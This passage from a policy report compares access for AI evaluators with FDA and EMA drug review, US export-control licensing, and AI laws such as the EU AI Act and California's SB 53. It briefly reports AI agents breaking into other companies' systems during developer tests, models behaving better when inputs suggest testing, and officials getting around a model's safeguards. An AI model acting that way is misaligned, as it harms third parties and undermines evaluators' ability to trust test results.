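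OpenMined met the same difficulty when it searched a private training set of more than 200,000 documents held by EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes how the evaluator used mock data to write a search for three common microbes, and EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it and returned a summary. The search for "RSV", a respiratory virus, missed 40% of the relevant documents, and 89% of the results it returned were irrelevant. OpenMined could calculate these figures only because the relevant documents were already known. On a company's real data, an evaluator might not notice these errors.

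*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists techniques that OpenMined can combine with enclaves for user logs and other personal data. One is differential privacy, which adds a little random noise to results so that nobody can work out what any one person wrote. This suits questions about averages but is useless to an investigator who needs to read the conversation where something went wrong.

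An enclave also can't verify that the company has put all the relevant data in it. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the Hugging Face investigators covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. An enclave would have proved which code ran on those transcripts, but it would not have shown that they were incomplete. Investigators would also still need to interview engineers who had noticed something odd.

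Gloria Z's greatest concern is whether the hardware can be trusted, because outsiders have no good way to inspect a chip for flaws or hidden weaknesses. The manufacturer keeps its lowest layers of software secret, and if its certification keys leaked, an attacker could forge an attestation. Encryption hides the contents of memory, but the pattern in which a program uses that memory can still reveal information. These weaknesses are more tolerable when the alternative is a contract and a promise than when a government might want to steal the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that secure evaluations between distrustful countries are one to four years away, and warns that they may need new chips.

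The Gemini test used one graphics chip and the GLM-5.1 test used eight, but Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of many machines. After the 2024 trial, they warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal how a model works.

An enclave delivers a result to the evaluator, but the contract still determines whether anyone else can see it. METR saw Anthropic's most informative evidence in full but could not publish most of it. For results that fit in a table, the company and the evaluator could agree before the test that the enclave will send the scores to the evaluator and a public registry at the same time. The company would then have to decide what to keep secret before it knew whether the result was embarrassing.

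## How do drug regulators examine trade secrets, and what has stayed hidden?

If a drug company wants a trial to support approval in the United States, it must first register the trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and set out exactly how it will collect and analyse the data, before it knows whether the results are embarrassing. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) explains that the company must later report the results using those methods and submit its raw data, which FDA statisticians use to run their own analyses.

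In exchange, the law protects the company's secrets. FDA employees who reveal a trade secret from an application can lose their jobs and go to prison. The regulator therefore sees nearly all the evidence, while everyone else sees much less. Researchers who later obtained regulators' files found that a great deal of evidence had not reached doctors and patients.

### What can the FDA demand?

Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to show the FDA that the drug is safe and works. The FDA doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous. If the company leaves out data the FDA needs, the FDA can refuse the application, and the company can't sell the drug.

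The company submits data on each patient, along with full case records for those who died during a trial or left because of side effects. FDA statisticians can then check choices that a summary would not show. Suppose 200 people take a drug and 200 take a placebo. In the drug group, 50 people drop out, many because the drug makes them ill, and 120 of the other 150 improve. In the placebo group, ten drop out and 110 of the other 190 improve. If the company counts only the people who finished, 80% improved on the drug and 58% on the placebo. If the FDA counts everyone who dropped out as a failure, the rates are 60% and 55%.

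The FDA also sends inspectors to the clinics that ran the trials and the factories that make the drugs. At a clinic, they compare the submitted data with patients' medical records, which can expose invented patients or unreported side effects. At a factory that makes prescription drugs, they can examine the building, records, processes and controls.

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug counts as "adulterated" if the owner of the factory delays, denies or limits an inspection, and selling an adulterated drug is illegal. This applies even if the FDA has found nothing wrong with the drug itself.

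The Act does exempt some records from factory inspections:

- financial data
- pricing data
- sales data, other than records of shipments
- personnel data, other than the qualifications of technical and professional staff
- research data, other than what drug law requires companies to keep or report

As a policy, the FDA also does not ordinarily ask for the results of a company's internal quality audits, because it wants companies to be frank in them. These exemptions do little harm in drug regulation, because the evidence about whether a drug works is elsewhere. They would do much more harm in AI, where a company's spending on computing power and its number of researchers help show how fast its models are improving.

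### What doctors didn't know about antidepressants

Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to check what doctors could learn from medical journals. They found 74 registered trials, with 12,564 patients, of 12 antidepressants that the agency had approved between 1987 and 2004. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. They then searched for a published article on each trial and asked the companies about any they couldn't find.

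| The FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every journal article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The companies had run another 23 trials, 31% of the total, that no article reported. According to the FDA's files, 51% of all 74 trials were positive.

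The 11 trials in the "published as positive anyway" column failed to show a significant benefit on the main outcome the company had chosen in advance. Each article highlighted a different, favourable result as if it had been the main one, and nine left out the planned outcome altogether. Readers couldn't have noticed the switch from the articles alone, but the researchers could because the FDA's files recorded the original plan.

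This made the drugs look better than they were. The researchers measured each drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, so that they could compare trials that used different scales. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of eight points, those averages would be 3.3 and 2.5 points.

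The drugs still beat the placebo on average, and the FDA had seen the failed trials when it approved them. But the secrecy misled the people who had to choose a treatment. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether researchers and companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* extended the study to 105 trials and found the same pattern, which nobody could have established without the FDA's reviews. Journals published all but one of the 53 positive trials but only 25 of the other 52, and ten of those 25 were reported as positive.

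Even those reviews have gaps by the time they reach the public. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers asked the FDA for everything it could release on six antidepressants. The files lacked a basic result, the average change in patients' symptoms, for nine trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit. The researchers found four of the missing results on a company's website. The files also left out trials that companies ran after approval.

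### Tamiflu and the full reports

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu, a flu drug made by Roche, partly because they believed it prevented serious complications such as pneumonia. A 2006 review by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had supported this belief. It relied on an earlier analysis of ten industry-funded trials, only two of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. When the reviewers tried to reproduce that analysis, Roche declined to provide the data, then sent only some of the files. The reviewers concluded that their earlier evidence on complications "may be unreliable".

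In 2010 they started again, using clinical study reports, the long technical documents that companies write for regulators. They got about 3,200 pages from Roche, and in 2011 a freedom of information request to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) brought tens of thousands more, though this was still only part of what Roche held. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, the reviewers say this material turned their understanding of the drug "on its head". For example, they found that patients had suffered serious adverse events in trials whose published papers didn't report any. They also learned how many trials there had been, which they needed to know to tell what was missing.

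With the fuller data, the Cochrane group found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by less than a day and that its effect on serious complications was unclear. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* repeats the charge that governments wasted billions of euros on the stockpiles. The charge relies partly on hindsight, since the 2009 epidemic turned out to be mild, but governments had paid for protection against complications without clear evidence that the drug provided it.

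Access to the reports has not settled whether oseltamivir's benefits justify its use. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* points out that the Cochrane group analysed everyone who took the drug, including people who turned out not to have flu. A separate analysis, funded by a grant from Roche, found that symptoms ended about a day sooner in adults and adolescents with confirmed flu, but found no benefit in people without it. In 2017 the World Health Organization moved the drug from its core list of essential medicines to a secondary list, according to *Modeling viral shedding and symptom outcomes in oseltamivir-treated experimental influenza infection*. Still, the reports allowed the two sides to argue about how to analyse the trials, most of which the 2006 reviewers had been unable to examine.

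### What companies leave out of their announcements

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For decades the agency treated these letters as confidential, so investors and patients had to rely on whatever the company chose to announce.

Peter Lurie and five colleagues at the FDA had access to the agency's letters declining to approve new drugs. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), they compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the release matched none of the agency's points. Gaffney (2015) reports in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* that the letters contained 687 separate statements about problems,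 of which 93 (14%) appeared in the press releases.

That figure probably overstates how badly companies misled people, because a long letter contains many minor points that no press release would cover. Companies were more open about the most expensive demands. Of the 32 letters that called for a new trial of safety or efficacy, 19 had a press release that mentioned it. But companies also left out serious findings. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this.

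Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to begin a full review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that companies had announced only 16 of 103 such refusals and had disclosed 5% of the agency's reasons. AI companies also write their own summaries of outside findings, in their system cards. Nobody has compared those summaries with the original findings, and doing so would be worth an embedded evaluator's time.

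### The FDA starts publishing its rejection letters

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters under the slogan "radical transparency". All the letters concerned drugs that the agency had later approved, and most were already public, as Eglovitch (2025) notes in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. The FDA made a bigger change that September, when it posted 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters soon after sending them.

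FDA staff remove trade secrets and confidential business information from complete response letters before publishing them, according to the agency's *Complete Response Letters* page. Some companies object, and in April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update* (2026) explains that the agency had been deciding what to redact without consulting the applicant. The petition asks for notice before publication and ten days to contest it, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. The request seems reasonable, as long as the FDA keeps the final decision and the ten-day limit holds.

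A more basic objection is that the policy may be unlawful. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) argues that the policy appears to break the agency's own regulations, which promise confidentiality for pending applications. The FDA seems to accept that its legal position could be stronger. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, asked Congress in April 2026 for explicit authority to release the letters' contents, and the agency has planned a rule that would widen the commissioner's discretion.

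The FDA has not kept its promise of prompt release. *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (Fierce Biotech, 2026) describes how the agency paused publication in April after the petition, confirmed the pause in July, and then released 14 letters within days. On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that publication seemed to have stopped again. But by December 2 the FDA had posted two letters that it sent in November, one to Summit Therapeutics about a lung cancer drug and one to Capricor Therapeutics about a muscular dystrophy treatment.

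Summit had already announced that the FDA wanted proof that patients lived longer, and that no approved treatment for the same patients had provided such proof. In *Watchdog Wednesday*, Hobbs (2026) reads this as a hint that the agency had changed its requirements, and argues that the FDA's warnings to both companies had been in plain sight. Readers can now compare the company's version with the letter. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns companies that investors may cite any discrepancy in court. At least one company has avoided this problem by publishing its rejection letter itself. Disc Medicine did so in February 2026, BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports.

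Redaction also takes staff time. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who favoured publishing the letters, later said the agency had held back because of "FDA resources", not industry objections. Josh Morrison quotes him in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* and argues that the policy will fail unless the agency can redact letters quickly and consistently. A public body that took over redaction from AI companies would face the same problem, and would need staff who knew which details of a training method matter to a rival.

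### Europe publishes more of the evidence

In 2015, the EMA had to publish its reasons for refusing a drug, while the FDA still kept its reasons confidential, as Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) observed. The EMA has also gone further than the FDA in publishing companies' evidence. Under its Policy 0070, it posts the clinical reports that companies submit, the kind of document the Tamiflu reviewers had to fight to get.

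The EMA adopted Policy 0070, on publishing clinical data, in 2014. It suspended the policy in 2018 because of its move to Amsterdam and extended the suspension because of the COVID-19 pandemic, with an exception for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. It relaunched the policy in September 2023, according to Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data*. Covington & Burling's *EMA Clinical Data Publication Policy to Cover All New Marketing Authorization Applications* (2024) explains that, for applications submitted from April 2025, the policy covers all new drugs, including those that the agency rejects or the company withdraws. If withdrawn applications were exempt, a company could keep bad results private by withdrawing just before a refusal.

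The suspension left a gap in the record. Instem's *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2* says the agency doesn't plan to collect reports on drugs it authorised during the suspension unless someone asks for them.

In Europe, the company must propose and justify redactions, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) decides whether to accept them. If a company withdraws an application, it has up to 60 days to submit its proposed redactions, and the EMA publishes the reports 150 days after the withdrawal, according to LexBlog. This gives companies the hearing that the American petition asks for while keeping a deadline.

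The FDA reanalyses patient-level data, whereas the EMA has traditionally relied much more on the companies' analyses. However, the EMA publishes more of the companies' own reports than the FDA does. Neither agency routinely gives the public the patient-level data, so outsiders can catch a hidden trial or a switched outcome more easily than they can redo the statistics.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

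| | Drugs in the United States | Drugs in the European Union | Frontier AI under the 2026 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse access? | The company, but it gives up approval or the right to sell | The company, but it gives up authorisation | The company, by declining a request, narrowing the scope or ending the agreement |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The company must show that the drug is safe and works | The company | Mostly the evaluator, since a company can release a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous |
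| Who decides on redaction? | The FDA | The EMA, after the company proposes and justifies each cut | Usually the company |
| Can outsiders recheck the data? | In part, from the FDA's reviews and letters | In part, from the published clinical reports | They can test a released model, but can rarely see internal evidence |

The most important difference is who can refuse access, because it affects how the examiner behaves. An AI evaluator who asks for an awkward log may not be invited back. An FDA reviewer can ask for an awkward dataset without risking the agency's access to the next drug, because the company pays the FDA fees under a system set by law and can't take its application to a friendlier American regulator.

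Who controls redaction matters almost as much. Drug companies also believe that rivals would profit from their files, and they are sometimes right. But in both drug systems a public body weighs that claim before anything is redacted, whereas Anthropic decided for itself what METR had to cut from its November assessment.

AI developers could copy trial registration without waiting for a regulator. Before seeing any results, a company would give its evaluator a list of every dangerous-capability test it planned to run, with the method and main measure for each. The evaluator could then notice if a test was missing from the final report, or if the company had replaced a worrying measure with a milder one. An evaluator can't tell from a list of scores, even a long one like METR received for Claude Mythos 5.1, whether the company ran other tests. The list of planned tests could stay confidential,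 so the company would give up little by sharing it.

Drug regulation differs from AI evaluation in several ways. In medicine, the evidence of safety is mostly separate from the most valuable secrets. A company can reveal how many patients died without revealing how it makes the pill, and a patent usually protects the drug even when rivals know its formula. In AI, the evidence about risk is often a trade secret, as it was in METR's November assessment. A public body could judge the conflict between disclosure and secrecy more fairly than the company could, but it couldn't eliminate that conflict.

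Drug trials also have outcomes that people broadly agree on, such as death or the length of an illness. Cotra points out that AI often lacks such measures. A rigid plan could stop evaluators from following up on unexpected results, so registration would suit standard capability tests better than open-ended searches for deception. A model, unlike a disease, can also behave better when its inputs suggest that it is being tested.

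The FDA normally takes many months to review a new drug. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, and a company may have a more capable model before a months-long review is over. Regulators could instead review a company's methods continuously and check each model more briefly, but that would be closer to embedding evaluators with legal powers than to drug approval.

An experimental drug mostly endangers the people who take it in a trial, so a check before sale comes early enough to protect everyone else. But an AI model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own tests and came mostly from a model that the company never meant to release. A rule that copied drug approval and applied only to products for sale would not have required anyone to examine that model.

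## How do export control offices review secret technology?

Under export control rules, an American company may need the government's permission before it sells or sends a sensitive machine, program or technical drawing abroad, even to one of its own offices. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, reviews products with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips. As in drug approval, the company has to disclose trade secrets to get permission, but the Bureau's staff also have to predict what a foreign buyer will do with the product.

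### From application to licence

Suppose an American firm wants to sell a chip-testing machine to a factory in Malaysia. According to the National Law Review, its application would typically give the machine's technical details, quantity and value, name the recipient and its owners, and explain what the factory will use the machine for. The firm would attach contracts and datasheets, and often a certificate of use signed by the buyer.

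The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, its rules for handling applications, sets a deadline for each stage:

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check | The Bureau, which may approve the application, move to deny it, or refer it to other departments | 9 |
| Wider review | Mainly Defense, Energy and State, which recommend approval or denial | 30 |
| Disagreement | The chair of an interdepartmental Operating Committee | 14 |
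| First appeal | The Advisory Committee on Export Policy, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Second appeal | The Export Administration Review Board, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Last appeal | The President | 5 to appeal |

These add up to 90 days, the legal limit for deciding an application or sending it to the President. The limit excludes time the Bureau of Industry and Security spends waiting for answers from the applicant or making certain checks abroad. In 2025 the Bureau processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

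A department that misses its 30-day deadline counts as having no objection, so an overworked department can let an application through by default. But a department that objects can appeal as far as the President. METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, but nobody had to settle the dispute.

A licence usually lasts four years and covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. For physical goods, it also sets a maximum quantity and value. The Bureau can add conditions, such as a duty to report or a ban on showing the technology to nationals of certain countries. The exporter must give these conditions in writing to whoever has to follow them. The Bureau can revoke a licence without notice and order the return of a shipment already on its way.

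### How much depends on the applicant's word?

The Bureau grants licences "in reliance on representations the applicant made". If the applicant lied or concealed an important fact, the licence is void from the day it was issued. This gives honest companies a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help officials recognise a false statement. A company that wrongly decides its product needs no licence may never apply.

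Officials also consider each party's reliability and any available intelligence, and they can send someone to visit the buyer before deciding. But they rarely make these visits. In fiscal year 2025, the Bureau completed 54 checks before licensing, about one for every 560 applications it handled in calendar year 2025.

Officials may also approve an application despite doubting the buyer's promises. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported in 2023 that the Bureau approved most requests to transfer controlled technology to Chinese companies, even though those companies were likely to share it with China's defence sector despite promising not to. Some of these companies were on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face strict licensing requirements.

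The Bureau says it has since become much stricter. It reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, while the Bureau granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The report is openly partisan, but a drop that large suggests that approval depends heavily on who is in charge, even when the review procedure changes little.

Even under strict licensing, officials can miss a buyer who secretly passes the goods on. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China, using purchases by companies in Southeast Asia as a cover.

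### Who can see the file?

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the government must withhold export licence applications, licences, decisions and investigation evidence from the public unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Researchers therefore can't normally get these records through freedom of information requests, which is how they got the FDA's reviews of antidepressants.

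Congress has much better access. The chair or the most senior opposition member of a committee with the right jurisdiction can demand any licensing information. Members can't publish what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret is against the national interest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, can see the files too. Departments that enforce export law must share relevant information with one another, while the Bureau can share it with other agencies case by case.

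A right like this, with the same ban on publishing, would have helped the British committee that had to ask Anthropic for METR's unredacted report.

In August 2025, Congress began requiring the Department of Commerce to report to its committees each year on licensing for listed companies and on end-use checks (Akin, *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress*, 2025). One lawyer told Export Compliance Daily that the requirement could lead the Bureau to examine the affected applications more closely, and that exporters should expect longer waits.

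### What happens when a buyer can't be checked?

In an end-use check, an American official visits the foreign buyer to confirm that it is a real business and is using the product as promised. The Bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 97% of them after shipment. An officer can count servers in a rack months after they arrive, but finding a technical file where it should be doesn't show whether somebody copied it. The same would be true of a model's weights, so checks before transfer matter more for AI than for most goods.

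American officials have no right to enter a factory abroad, so they need the buyer's cooperation and usually the host government's. If the Bureau can't complete a check for reasons outside the American government's control, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List. The eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* gives examples of such reasons, including a buyer who can't account for the goods, a buyer officials can't find, and a host government that won't cooperate.

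A listed buyer can no longer use licensing exemptions. Even for goods that need no licence, it must sign a statement agreeing to checks on its purchases from the last five years. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* points out that being listed also hurts the American seller, whose ability to ship depends on the check. The buyer normally gets off the list by passing a check.

Since October 2022, the Bureau can also move a buyer to the Entity List if the host government keeps refusing to cooperate and the check is still incomplete after 60 days, JD Supra explains. This can be unfair to an honest company whose government blocks the visit, but it gives the company a reason to press its government to allow one.

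The policy seems to have had some effect. Export Compliance Daily reports that a Bureau official said it had improved Chinese cooperation, and that the Bureau removed three companies from the list after completing their checks. More completed visits give inspectors more chances to find leaks, but they don't prove that less technology is leaking.

### What did auditors find?

The threat of listing works only if the Bureau carries it out. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Of 676 checks, 544 were favourable, 38 found signs of a violation, and 94 were "unverified" because officers couldn't complete them.

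The Bureau put the buyers from only eight of those 94 cases on the Unverified List, and none from 2022. Listing was optional, but staff told the auditors that they should have nominated the parties in 19 more cases. Staff were also supposed to add every unverified party to an internal watch list, which triggers closer screening of later applications. They never added 15 of the parties, and added another 19 only after the auditors asked.

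The auditors also found weaknesses earlier in the process. Staff searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and most of those interviewed didn't know about or use the Bureau's main guidelines for choosing targets. One employee looked at shipments from the past year, another at shipments up to five years old. The central system was missing supporting records for 111 of the 157 files the auditors examined. Staff later supplied documents for 79 of these, but in seven cases they couldn't find any records, not even the officer's report of the visit.

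According to the Inspector General, the Bureau checks less than 1% of exported items each year. The Bureau objected that most American exports, such as farm products, are outside its authority or pose little risk. The objection is fair, but nobody has published a figure that counts only risky shipments.

Checking 1% of shipments could still deter a regular smuggler. If the Bureau chose shipments at random, someone who sent 100 illegal ones would have about a 63% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), but a smuggler who needed only one shipment would face a 1% chance. Good targeting should raise these chances, but the auditors concluded that the Bureau had "no real ability to measure" how much its checks improve compliance.

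The Bureau said that almost 20% of the Russia and Belarus checks were not favourable, and took this as a sign that checks work. The checks clearly catch some problems, but the Bureau chose these targets because they looked risky, so the figure can't show how many violators it missed. The same limitation applies to the State Department's similar programme for weapons exports, in which fewer than a third of the cases closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

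Staffing explains part of the problem. During the audited period, the Bureau had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad. The GAO found that the Bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but it had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. The Bureau also rejected the Inspector General's recommendation to work out how many risky shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage rushed visits.

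The Inspector General printed the Bureau's objections in full and did not change its own findings. Evaluators could likewise print AI companies' objections in their reports without giving the companies a right of approval.

### When export rules get in an evaluator's way

American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". This could affect an AI evaluator working in a company's American office. For example, a British biologist reading a model's answers about pathogens might see export-controlled production methods. A licence to share technology with an organisation normally covers its permanent foreign employees too, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can exclude some nationalities. A short-term contractor might need separate permission.

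The United States has no export control specifically for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created one for the most powerful closed models, but the government never enforced it. A new rule formally removed the category for weights on November 19, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A company therefore doesn't need a licence to give a foreign evaluator white-box access just because the model is powerful, although other controls may apply to particular information or people.

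The Bureau of Industry and Security made this change in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H200 chips. The enclave test on GLM-5.1 used eight, so an ordinary evaluation wouldn't come close to the threshold by itself.

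The U.S. government can still cut off access to a model quickly. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Egan (2026), a former government lawyer, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

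Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest AI models (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

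The order lasted 18 days, longer than the ten business days METR later had with Mythos 5.1. An order with the same terms would bar the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute and any foreign employee of an American evaluator. They are among the people best able to find out how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is. A future order could exempt named evaluators who work on the company's own systems. This would keep the model from foreign customers but let the tests continue.

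### What could AI evaluation borrow?

Companies have more reason to be accurate when they must disclose information to get permission. If permission to release a model depended on a statement like OpenAI's assurance to METR about its internal results, and a false statement voided that permission, OpenAI would have much more to lose from a careless answer. Someone would still need to check a sample of the answers, and do so more often than the Bureau visits buyers before licensing.

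Evaluators could adopt a version of the Unverified List without any new law. When a company declines a request, the published report would mark the related safety claim as "unverified", whatever the company's reason. Anthropic dropped the check of how it divided its computing power, so any claim about its spending on safety would get this label. The label wouldn't accuse the company of lying, and the company could remove it by allowing the check. Labeling should be automatic, because the Bureau's staff often failed to act on blocked checks even though they didn't have to worry about being invited back.

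Export control is a poor model for showing the public whether a secret review works. In its annual report, the Bureau claims that controls had a "positive impact" on national security and lists penalties, convictions and the number of checks, but not their results. The Inspector General could count missing visit reports and forgotten listings because it had access to the Bureau's records. Any public body that reviews AI companies' secrets will need an auditor with the same access, who can publish how often the reviewers checked a claim, how often a company refused, and what happened next.

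## What access do AI laws require, and what may companies withhold?

The European Union's AI Act is the only AI law in force in Europe or the United States that lets a public body examine a frontier model whether or not its developer agrees. California makes companies publish information about their models' risks, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The White House accord of September 2026, a promise without the force of law, also calls for outside auditors.

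| | Who may examine the model or company? | What must they be shown? | What may the company redact? | Who settles a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | The model, and documents needed to check compliance | It can't refuse the Commission on grounds of trade secrecy, but the Commission must keep the secrets | The Commission, then the EU's courts |
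| California (SB 53) | No outsider has a right to | Only what the company publishes or reports to the state | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets or security | The Attorney General, through the courts |
| New York (RAISE Act) | No outside auditor has a right to | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | The Attorney General, through the courts |
| Illinois (SB 315) | An auditor the company hires, from 2028 | "All materials reasonably necessary" for the audit | Nothing the auditor needs, but the published report can have cuts | The Attorney General, through the courts |
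| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody |

### The European Union

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can ask a company for documents. If these don't show whether the company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which other programs use a model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

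The Act doesn't mention activations or the chain of thought, so a company could argue that a particular kind of access isn't "appropriate". But the Commission decides first, and a company that disagrees has to challenge the decision. Under the 2026 contracts, by contrast, an evaluator who wants more access has to persuade the company.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and to request only data that is "strictly necessary". The limit on requests could hamper open-ended searches, as would the Frontier Model Forum's similar "minimum information" rule. Drug regulators have a similar duty to protect trade secrets, but the European Medicines Agency also publishes companies' clinical reports. The Act has no equivalent policy, so the public may learn little from an evaluation.

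The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems. The Commission may soon consider that argument. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

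The Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet the Act's duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search and find no qualified evaluator. Evaluators should get access that is "appropriate" to the risk and the test. The proposed access levels AL1 to AL3 are meant to define this more concretely.

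The Code's rules on publication are stricter. When evaluators study a model after its release, a signatory can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk or a similar exception applies. OpenAI's new agreements let it ask for a delay, and it has announced no maximum length. However, an evaluator who gets too little access can only complain to the Commission's AI Office, which may not act.

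### California's exceptions

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though a company that involved none can comply by saying so.

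Companies may make redactions "necessary to protect" their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The word "necessary" should rule out redactions that merely avoid embarrassment. But no official routinely compares the redacted and full texts, and most of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment could plausibly count as a trade secret.

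Companies can also withhold a lot without redacting anything, because they write the required summaries themselves. They can leave out a worrying result without marking the omission or giving a reason. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" would very likely be allowed.

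Martinez points out that the redaction clause covers only published documents. It therefore doesn't let a company black out parts of what it sends to the state, which includes a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries, because the text of the law on Counsel Stack exempts them from California's public records law, along with incident reports and employees' complaints. Researchers therefore could not study these files as Turner and colleagues studied the FDA's.

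Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance". The state has to rely on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. In August 2026, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

### Why didn't the Hugging Face attack count?

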